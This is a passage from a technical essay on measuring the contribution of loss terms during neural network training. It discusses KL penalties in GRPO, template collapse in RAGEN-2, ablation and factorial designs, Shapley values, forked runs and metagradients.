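| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% |

Gradient measurements could easily have missed how important the penalty was. Kaddour describes this version of GRPO as a "snapshot-KL" baseline, which suggests that its reference is the policy that generated the current batch rather than a fixed model. The program makes several passes over each batch. In the first, the policy is still identical to the snapshot, so the penalty's expected gradient is zero. In later passes, the penalty pulls the policy back towards the snapshot. The next batch has a new snapshot, so the expected gradient starts from zero again.

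Gradients logged only in the first pass would therefore show no systematic contribution from the penalty at any point in training. Kaddour recorded the norm of the total gradient in this pass.

If this explanation is right, removing the penalty should make little difference when training uses each batch only once. Kaddour doesn't report that comparison, but other results fit the explanation. On sequences of length 8, with 32 responses per prompt, GRPO with the penalty had a 4.3% error with one pass over each batch, 37.6% with two and 6.3% with four. GRPO can therefore learn this task well without pull from a snapshot, as long as it doesn't reuse the data.

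Kaddour also removed the penalty from only some of the data, by setting the loss to zero for every group in which all 32 responses had the same reward. All advantages are zero in such a group, so the reward contributes no gradient and zeroing the loss removes only the penalty. With four passes per batch, this raised the error from 6.3% to 29.7%, averaged over 30 seeds. About 90% of groups contained no correct response at the start of training, so the change initially affected most of the data.

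On this task, the GRPO baseline finished with errors of 4.4%, 6.3% and 12.7% in different experiments with apparently the same settings. Removing the penalty had effects much larger than these differences. However, those effects were measured in a small network on an artificial task, and the paper's experiments on language models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters did not include a run without the penalty.

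### Effects through the sampled data

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the responses it trains on, so a loss term can also affect the other terms by changing which responses are sampled at the next step. Per-term gradients are computed only on the current batch, so they can't show what the policy would have sampled without the term.

This can have a large effect when success is rare. With two symbols and sequences of length 8, a random output is correct about 0.4% of the time, so a group of 32 responses has a 12% chance of containing at least one correct response. If the policy drifts without a KL penalty until its success rate is 0.04%, that chance falls to 1.3%, and the reward has a gradient on only about a tenth as many prompts.

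In the log of the run with the penalty, almost all the learning would appear to come from the reward, because correct responses produce the reward's gradient. But the penalty kept those responses likely enough to sample.

### RAGEN-2 and reward variance

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) uses per-term gradient norms to explain a failure in language models trained as agents. Its main experiments train a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. During training, the model's reasoning can turn into stock phrases that hardly depend on the puzzle. The paper calls this template collapse.

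Researchers often monitor entropy to detect a loss of variety, but entropy can stay high during template collapse. If X is the input and Z the model's reasoning, then

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning Z, and H(Z|X) is its variety when the input X stays the same. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input. In template collapse, H(Z|X) remains high while I(X; Z) falls. Wang and colleagues estimate the mutual information by comparing the probability of each piece of reasoning under its own input with its probability under the other inputs in the batch.

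Their explanation starts with the variance of the rewards that different responses to the same prompt receive. If the advantage is the reward minus its average for the prompt, the reward's gradient g_task satisfies

‖g_task(x)‖ ≤ √Var(R|x) · √E‖∇log π_θ‖²

When all responses to a prompt earn nearly the same reward, this gradient must be small. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus don't depend on the reward, so their combined gradient g_reg needn't shrink. Wang and colleagues define a dominance ratio for each prompt:

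ρ(x) = ‖g_reg(x)‖ / (‖g_task(x)‖ + ‖g_reg(x)‖)

This ratio is the norm share of the two regularizers, counted as one term. Suppose g_reg has norm 1 and the second square root in the bound is 10. The ratio is then at least 9% when the reward variance is 1, at least 50% when the variance is 0.01, and 100% when the variance is 0.

Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by reward variance into six equal groups and reported the gradient norms for each group, but not the ratio. The norm of the reward's gradient rose with each step up in variance, while the norm of the regularizers' gradient stayed about the same. They conclude that regularizers dominate the updates from low-variance prompts and gradually erase differences between the model's reasoning on different inputs.

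The proposed remedy is to train only on the prompts with the highest reward variance at each step. This raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. Filtering also improved the average for other model sizes and training algorithms, though it lowered some individual scores. Filtering could work even if the explanation for it is wrong, so the explanation needs separate evidence.

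### Do the regularizers cause the collapse?

The measured norms don't settle this, partly because the paper describes them in two ways. According to the text, reward gradients "nearly vanish" in the lowest-variance groups, but according to a figure caption, "substantial task gradients persist" there, though they carry almost no useful signal.

Gradients could plausibly persist because the bound doesn't cover every algorithm in the paper. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the factor that would otherwise make the gradient small. PPO uses a second network to predict rewards, and errors in its predictions produce non-zero advantages even when all the rewards are equal. In both cases, much of the measured gradient norm can be sampling noise.

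If so, the regularizers' norm share on these prompts could be well below 100%, and noise from the reward term could be the reason the model comes to depend less on the input. Weakening the regularizers would not remove that noise. An experiment in FrozenLake, a navigation task with random moves, is consistent with this account: mutual information fell steadily as Wang and colleagues made the environment more random.

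They also ran an intervention on Sokoban that they describe as direct causal evidence. At each step, they divided the prompts into quarters by reward variance, and they trained four models, each on only one quarter.

| Quarter | Reward variance | Success rate | Mutual-information estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 |
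| Lowest | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 |

Mutual information fell from each quarter to the next. The success rate did not fall every time, though the paper claims it did. A difference of 0.3 points means little, however, because the unfiltered baseline alone ranges from 12.9% to about 17% in different tables.

These runs are good evidence that the choice of prompts matters. But all four models trained with the same regularizers, so the comparison can't show that the regularizers caused the drop in mutual information. Low-variance prompts also give the model less to learn from, and they may be puzzles it always solves or always fails. Training on the lowest-variance quarter of prompts with and without the regularizers would separate these possibilities. If the regularizers are the cause, mutual information should recover without them.

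Another result is harder to reconcile with the explanation. In a separate set of Sokoban runs, a model trained only on the lower-variance half of the prompts reached a success rate of 29%, compared with 17% for a model trained on all of them and 44% for one trained on the higher-variance half. If updates from low-variance prompts were the main cause of the failure, the model trained only on those prompts should have done worst. It did have the lowest mutual-information estimate of the three, but its 0.47 was only slightly below the 0.54 of the model trained on all the prompts.

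If this explanation is right, weakening the regularizers should also protect mutual information, as filtering does. In one experiment, filtering kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of 8. Suppose the discarded prompts have no reward gradient and the regularizers' gradient is the same on every prompt. Filtering then makes the reward's batch-averaged gradient 2.5 times as large relative to the regularizers' gradient. Dividing the regularizers' weights by 2.5 would have the same effect on this ratio, so it should protect mutual information about as well.

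Wang and colleagues found a different pattern when they varied the strength of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. These changes affected entropy more than mutual information, and rarely produced a model with high mutual information and clearly better performance. Filtering improved both mutual information and performance. In another comparison, mutual information fell sharply in the unfiltered baseline but stayed stable in runs with entropy regularization, KL regularization or filtering. This is evidence against the idea that regularizers erase the model's dependence on its input, because mutual information should then have fallen faster in the regularized runs than in the baseline.

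There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the KL penalty is the cause. The penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model's responses to each input, and those responses depend on the input. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that a policy close enough to the reference on every input has nearly the same mutual information as the reference, although they note that the bound is too loose to give useful numbers for language models.

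The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause. It directly increases H(Z|X), the variety of reasoning on a single input, so mutual information falls unless the total variety H(Z) increases by at least as much. But the six-group measurement combines the two regularizers into one norm, so it can't separate the effect of the entropy bonus, which may reduce input dependence, from that of the other regularizer, which may preserve it. A constant norm across the groups also doesn't mean the gradient has the same direction on every prompt.

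Kaddour's experiment with equal-reward groups shows that a high dominance ratio isn't enough to tell whether a regularizer is harmful. In those groups, the KL penalty supplies the entire gradient in the later passes, so its norm share is 100%, yet removing it raised the error almost fivefold. In RAGEN-2, by contrast, discarding prompts with little reward variance usually improved the model. The two experiments differ in task, model size and probably the reference model used for the penalty. Any of these differences might determine whether the penalty's gradient on uninformative prompts stabilises training or hinders it.

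## What can retraining show that logging cannot, and are there cheaper interventions?

A retraining ablation shows how training ends without a loss term. The result includes the effects of changes in the training path, step size and sampled data, which a log of a single run can't capture. But each ablation estimates the difference for only one set of other terms, one weight, one choice of training settings and one stopping point. It doesn't show how the term acted, when it mattered or whether another term could have replaced it.

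### Remove-one, add-one and factorial designs

Suppose an objective has a main loss and several optional terms. A remove-one design trains with all of them, then leaves out each optional term in turn. An add-one design trains with the main loss alone, then adds each optional term in turn. A full factorial design trains with every combination of the optional terms.

Removing and adding a term can give very different results. The Gram penalty that Arefin and colleagues tested, for example, helped much less alongside weight decay than on its own. Their four versions form a full factorial for two terms, so they also measure the interaction:

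I = M(both) − M(A) − M(B) + M(neither)

If M is the reduction in loss, in ten-thousandths of a nat, this is 191 − 142 − 172 + 0 = −123. A negative interaction means the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Interactions are also harder to measure. If one run's result has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.4σ, and the interaction, which combines four runs, has a standard deviation of 2σ.

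The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the terms could join, can divide the joint improvement among them:

φ_k = (1/n) Σ_S [M(S ∪ {k}) − M(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

Here n is the number of optional terms, S runs over all sets of the other terms, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of those sets with the same size as S. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the Shapley value as the leave-one-out effect averaged over all subsets. For the two regularizers it gives:

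| Term | Effect if added first | Effect if added second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram penalty | 142 | 19 | 80.5 |
| Weight decay | 172 | 49 | 110.5 |

Unlike the two remove-one effects, the Shapley values sum to 191, the total improvement. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members, so each regularizer's value includes half of the −123 interaction.

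A Shapley value doesn't predict the result of any particular change to the objective. Removing the Gram penalty from the full recipe lowers performance by 19, although the penalty's Shapley value is 80.5. The value also averages over combinations of terms that nobody would use. For example, a KL penalty has no effect without a reward, because the policy never leaves the reference model. In an objective with only those two terms, including that case makes the penalty's Shapley value half of its effect when the reward is present. Shapley values can also change with the choice of baseline. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which applies the method to training settings, measures every subset of changes against a default configuration.

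The standard program for PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, has at least nine features that the original PPO paper omits or barely describes. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained simulated walking robots with all 16 combinations of four of these features (a factorial design), using five seeds and choosing the learning rate separately for each combination. Reward scaling, network initialisation and a falling learning rate each had a large effect on reward. Testing all nine features would have taken 512 combinations, more than their computing budget allowed.

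They then compared PPO's update rule with that of an older algorithm, TRPO, each with and without the extra features. The features changed performance more than the choice of update rule did, although researchers had widely credited the update rule for PPO's advantage. Removing the features from PPO alone would not have shown how they affect TRPO.

### The cost of a design

With four optional terms, a remove-one or add-one design takes 5 runs and a full factorial takes 16. Repeating each run with several seeds and learning rates multiplies these numbers:

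| Repetition | Remove-one | Full factorial |
|---|---|---|
| One seed | 5 | 16 |
| Three seeds | 15 | 48 |
| Three seeds and three learning rates | 45 | 144 |

If each run took 16,000 GPU-hours, as each ablation did for Khatri and colleagues, the runs in the last row would take 720,000 and 2.3 million GPU-hours. Tuning the learning rate with one seed, then training three new seeds at the best rate, would reduce the totals to 30 and 96 runs, or 480,000 and 1.5 million GPU-hours.

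The factorial does use its runs efficiently. Each term is present in 8 of the 16 combinations and absent from the other 8, so even with one seed its average effect has a standard error of 0.5σ. Remove-one comparisons need eight seeds per configuration, or 40 runs, for the same precision. But the factorial's estimate averages over all combinations of the other terms, so if the terms interact, it can differ from the effect of removing the term from the full objective.

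A researcher can also train a carefully chosen half of the 16 combinations. Eight runs can separate each term's average effect from the interactions between pairs of terms, as long as interactions among three terms are negligible. But they can't separate all the pairwise interactions from one another. For example, the interaction between the first two terms is mixed with the interaction between the last two.

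### Why the learning rate needs retuning

Suppose an optional term is an exact copy of the main loss. With plain gradient descent, removing the copy halves every step, so the copy would look useful in a short ablation. Doubling the learning rate in the run without the copy reproduces the original run exactly, so the copy's only effect was to make the steps larger.

As in the earlier examples with Adam and clipping, an ablation at the original learning rate measures the combined effect of the term's content and its influence on step size. That is appropriate for deciding whether to delete the term and change nothing else. To find out whether the term contributes something that a different learning rate can't, the researcher must tune the learning rate separately for the runs with and without it.

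Both versions should be tuned over the same number of learning rates. The best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is, and trying more rates increases this bias. Training new seeds at the chosen rates removes it from the final comparison.

### A gradient-matched control

The same problem arises when a researcher swaps one loss for another at the same weight. Shitara and Ochiai (2026), in *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise*, trained models to convert videos of continuous signing into sequences of signs. The main loss scores the whole sequence. They added an auxiliary loss for classifying each frame, using rough labels made by spreading the signs evenly over the video.

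One study compared three versions of an auxiliary loss on frame labels: ordinary cross-entropy, and generalized and symmetric cross-entropy, which are designed to tolerate wrong labels. Without the auxiliary loss, one model had a word error rate of 24.8%. With the loss at a weight of 25, the rate was 26.7% for ordinary cross-entropy, 23.9% for the generalized form and 23.0% for the symmetric form. Frame labels therefore seemed to hurt with ordinary cross-entropy and help with the other two losses.

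But the three losses had very different gradients. If the model gives the correct class a probability p, the gradient on that class's score has size 1 − p for ordinary cross-entropy and p^q(1 − p) for the generalized form, where q was 0.7. The first is larger by a factor of p^(−q). At the start, the model gives each of 1,296 classes the same probability, so ordinary cross-entropy has about 150 times the gradient of the generalized form and about ten times that of the symmetric form.

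Shitara and Ochiai then lowered the weight of ordinary cross-entropy to match each alternative's initial gradient:

| Auxiliary loss | Weight | Weight × initial gradient | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24.8% |
| Ordinary | 0.166 | 0.17 | 24.8% |
| Generalized | 25 | 0.17 | 23.9% |
| Ordinary | 2.508 | 2.51 | 23.4% |
| Symmetric | 25 | 2.51 | 23.0% |
| Ordinary | 25 | 25.0 | 26.7% |

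Matching the gradients reduced one alternative's advantage from 2.8 to 0.9 percentage points and the other's from 3.7 to 0.4. With a suitable weight, ordinary cross-entropy also did better than no auxiliary loss. The original comparison had mostly measured the effect of giving cross-entropy too much weight.

The remaining differences are too small to interpret. Every result in the table comes from a single seed, and the standard deviation between runs at a weight of 25 was 0.2 to 0.8 points. The results for the alternative losses also come from the same runs that Shitara and Ochiai used to choose those losses' settings, which favours the alternatives.

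The match also holds only at the start. Shitara and Ochiai note that, at equal weights, the ratio of the ordinary cross-entropy gradient to the generalized one falls from 150 to 1.6 as p rises to about one half. At the reduced weight, the ordinary gradient is then about 94 times smaller than the generalized one. A stricter control would record the norm of one loss's gradient on the shared parameters throughout training and rescale the other's to match at every step.

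### Replacing a term's gradient

To separate the effect of a loss term's gradient direction from its effect on step size, a researcher can scramble the direction while keeping the size. At each step, the training program computes the term's gradient and randomly flips the signs of its entries before adding it to the other gradients. This preserves the gradient's norm exactly, along with each entry's squared value, which matters for Adam.

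In the earlier Adam example, one parameter received a constant gradient of 1 from the main term and 9 from the auxiliary term. With random signs, the average squared gradient is 1 + 81 = 82, so √v̂ is about 9:

| Auxiliary gradient | Movement due to main term | Average total movement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10η | η |
| Random signs | 0.11η | 0.11η |
| Removed | η | η |

The ablation shows no effect on the parameter's total movement because two effects cancelled. The random-sign run shows that the auxiliary gradient slowed the movement caused by the main term but also moved the parameter itself.

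Random signs add noise, which can itself be harmful. They also average out over many steps, whereas a real gradient can keep pushing in one direction, so matching the norm at every step doesn't match the total displacement.

Shuffling the term's targets among the training examples is a gentler alternative. The loss and the network stay the same, but the targets no longer match their inputs. The program may still need to rescale the gradient, because shuffling can change its norm. Lin's predictor did not collapse with shuffled targets, so preventing collapse did not require correct ones. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment by Mueller and colleagues, an auxiliary task helped with correct labels and hurt with shuffled ones, so its benefit depended on correct labels.

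### Forked and windowed runs

A researcher can also train two copies of a saved checkpoint for a while, one with the term and one without. Both copies should start with the same optimizer state and use the same data in the same order. If the main run serves as the copy with the term, only the copy without it takes extra compute. Testing four terms at five checkpoints each, for 5% of training each time, then takes as much compute as one additional full run.

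*ForkMerge* (2023) uses forks to improve training. It trains one branch on the main task alone and another on the main and auxiliary tasks together, then merges them with a mixing weight between 0 and 1. This takes two branches, whereas a grid search over loss weights needs a separate run for each weight.

With Adam, a short fork also partly separates the effect of a term's direction from its effect on step size. If β_1 = 0.9 and β_2 = 0.999, the removed term's past gradients almost disappear from the momentum within 50 steps, but its past squared gradients keep 90% of their weight after 100 steps. The other terms' gradients therefore keep nearly their old scaling for a while.

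*MathaMAGICal* used longer forks to test four kinds of arithmetic data, each of which could be a separate loss term. The researchers forked a 152-million-parameter model when it had just begun to solve held-out problems, then trained each branch for eight passes over its data. The branch without worked examples solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 for a control branch that lost the same amount of randomly chosen data. The branch without simple arithmetic facts solved 126. The control separates the effect of losing particular data from the effect of having less data.

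Forks can mislead if the researcher compares the branches too soon. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained by Arefin and colleagues, weight decay made the loss worse for most of training and better at the end. A fork judged after a few hundred steps would have made removing weight decay look better.

The remedy is to split the run into two branches, switch the term off in one of them for a chosen window, then switch it back on and continue both to the end. A branch that starts halfway through training adds half the compute of a full run. Testing four windows that start at 0, 25, 50 and 75% of training therefore takes the compute of 2.5 extra runs per term.

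The opposite experiment switches a term on only during the window. This tests whether using the term in that period is sufficient, while switching it off tests whether it is necessary in that period, given its presence at other times. The two tests can disagree when either early or late use of the term is enough. Switching it off in one period then has no effect, even though using it only in that period gives the full benefit.

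Learned loss weights can suggest which windows to try. *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation* (2020) trained a second network to combine the losses in an experiment on indoor scenes. That network emphasised the auxiliary tasks for about the first 50 steps, then shifted towards the main task. Testing whether this schedule beats constant weights would take a windowed run.

### Metagradients

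A metagradient gives the derivative of the final measure with respect to every loss weight at once, including each term's weight at each step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, treat the whole training run as a function:

f(z) = φ(A(z))

The input z contains the numbers under study, such as loss weights. The training algorithm A turns z into a trained model, and φ measures that model, for example by its validation loss. The metagradient is ∇f(z), where f(z) = φ(A(z)).

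Each training step turns a state s_t, which contains the parameters and the optimizer's averages, into the next state s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z). The chain rule then gives

∇f(z) = Σ_t (∂φ/∂s_{t+1}) (∂h_t/∂z)

The factor ∂h_t/∂z is the direct effect of z on one step. The factor ∂φ/∂s_{t+1} is the effect of that step's result on the final measure through all the later steps.

For plain gradient descent and the weight w_k of loss L_k, this becomes

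dM/dw_k = −η Σ_t a_{t+1}·∇L_k(θ_t)

a_T = ∇M(θ_T), a_t = a_{t+1} − ηH_t a_{t+1}

where H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. First-order credit uses ∇M(θ_t) in place of a_{t+1}. It therefore measures what a movement did to M at the time, while the metagradient measures how much of that effect survives to the end.

In the earlier one-parameter run, the path integral attributed 27% of the improvement in the main loss to the auxiliary term. The metagradient for the term's weight is +20.4, so slightly increasing the weight raises the final main loss, which agrees with the ablation. The per-step derivatives sum to −1.0 over the first four steps and +21.4 over the last six, so the best small change would be to strengthen the term early and weaken it later. The path integral attributed −289 to the early movements, but each later step erases 40% of any displacement, so almost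 none of that benefit lasts.

### REPLAY

The calculation runs backwards from the last step, so it needs every training state in reverse order. For a model with seven billion parameters, the parameters and Adam's two averages take 84 gigabytes, and 10,000 such states would take 840 terabytes. REPLAY, the algorithm that Engstrom and colleagues developed, recomputes most states instead of storing them. This works if training is deterministic, with a fixed data order and fixed random numbers. The steps are:

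1. Run the training and save only the starting state of each of k equal segments.
2. Replay the last segment, saving the starts of k shorter segments within it. Repeat this until a segment has only k steps, and save all their states.
3. Work backwards through those steps, adding each one's contribution to the metagradient, then delete their states.
4. Move to the preceding segment and do the same, until reaching the start of training.

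For T training steps, REPLAY stores about k log_k T states and runs the training 1 + log_k T times. With 10,000 steps and k = 10, it stores about 40 states and runs the training five times. With k = 100, it stores about 200 states and runs the training three times.

The program also has to differentiate through each step's gradient calculation, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that the whole process takes three to five times as much computation as training one model. With four loss terms, a metagradient therefore saves little computation compared with the five runs of a remove-one design. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using metagradients to optimise small numbers of training settings. Metagradients have an advantage when there are thousands of weights, such as one per term per step, because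 the computation needed for a single metagradient hardly depends on the number of weights.

Engstrom and colleagues computed metagradients for models with up to two billion parameters, but standard training often gave infinite or unhelpful values because tiny changes in the settings could make the metagradients vary wildly. In an image classifier, they made the metagradients more stable by moving the normalisation layers and scaling down the final output, which slightly reduced accuracy. The metagradients then describe the modified training procedure, which may not be the one the researcher uses.

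Long runs also make metagradients less reliable. In a model with 86 million parameters, *MathaMAGICal* found that the metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step as the calculation moved backwards, and it overflowed over 30,518 steps. Clipping kept it finite, but the predicted effects of removing data had rank correlations of only 0.17 and 0.22 with the results of retraining. Over 100-step windows in the larger model, the median correlation was at least 0.86. The dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint, which is much closer to what a training log contains, had almost no correlation with the retraining results.

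Very short horizons also work poorly. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) used metagradients to weight the training examples for reward models, which learn from human preferences to score responses. Dividing training into up to 20 segments worked well, but differentiating through only a step or so at a time significantly harmed performance. Noise may be one reason. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (Du, Zhao and Li, 2026) found that one-step metagradients had a signal-to-noise ratio about ten times lower than the main network's gradients, though larger batches helped.

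Reinforcement learning adds another complication because sampled responses are discrete. Replaying the responses and differentiating through the updates leaves out the loss weight's effect on which responses the policy samples.

### From the derivative to the effect of removal

A metagradient describes a small change in a weight, while an ablation reduces the weight to zero. If the final measure M is a smooth function of the weight w, the two are related by

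M(w_k) − M(0) = ∫₀^{w_k} (dM/dw) dw

In the one-parameter run, the derivative varies considerably over this range:

| Auxiliary weight | Final main loss | Metagradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| 1 | 26.5 | 20.4 |

Extrapolating from the metagradient at a weight of 1 predicts that removing the term will lower the loss by 20.4, but the actual reduction is 16.2. Combining all three metagradients by Simpson's rule gives 16.1, but this requires training at a weight of zero, which is the ablation itself.

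Extrapolation works better for smaller changes. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a language model. Removing more data made the predictions less accurate. Removing a whole loss term may be a much larger change than removing 1% of the data.

A single metagradient also can't show interactions between loss terms. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains for training examples, one metagradient gives a prediction for every possible subset. These predictions are linear, so the predicted effect of removing two terms is always the sum of the predicted effects of removing each one.

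*MathaMAGICal* shows a sharper contrast between small changes and removal. Worked examples had an average metagradient score near zero, because some helped and others hurt, yet removing them all stopped the model from learning to solve the test problems. The scores cover only 100 steps, while the removal lasted eight passes over the data, so the longer duration may explain part of the difference.

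The calculation fails when the result jumps at a threshold weight. In the earlier example with two minima, the derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold, so integrating it would predict no effect. Training at several weights between zero and the current value can reveal such a jump.

### Choosing an intervention

The costs below are in addition to the original run.

| Question | Intervention | Extra compute |
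|---|---|---|
| Can I delete this term and leave everything else alone? | Remove it and retrain | One run per seed |
| Would a well-tuned recipe still benefit from it? | Remove it and retune both versions | One run per version, learning rate and seed |
| Do the terms duplicate or depend on one another? | Full factorial | 15 runs for four optional terms |
| Does its direction matter, or just its size? | Random signs or shuffled targets | One run, plus separate gradients |
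| What does it do over the next few hundred steps? | Fork a checkpoint | The length of the fork |
| When does it affect the final model? | Switch it off for a window, then finish training | 2.5 runs for four evenly spaced starts |
| Should its weight be slightly higher or lower? | Metagradient | Three to five runs, for all weights together |
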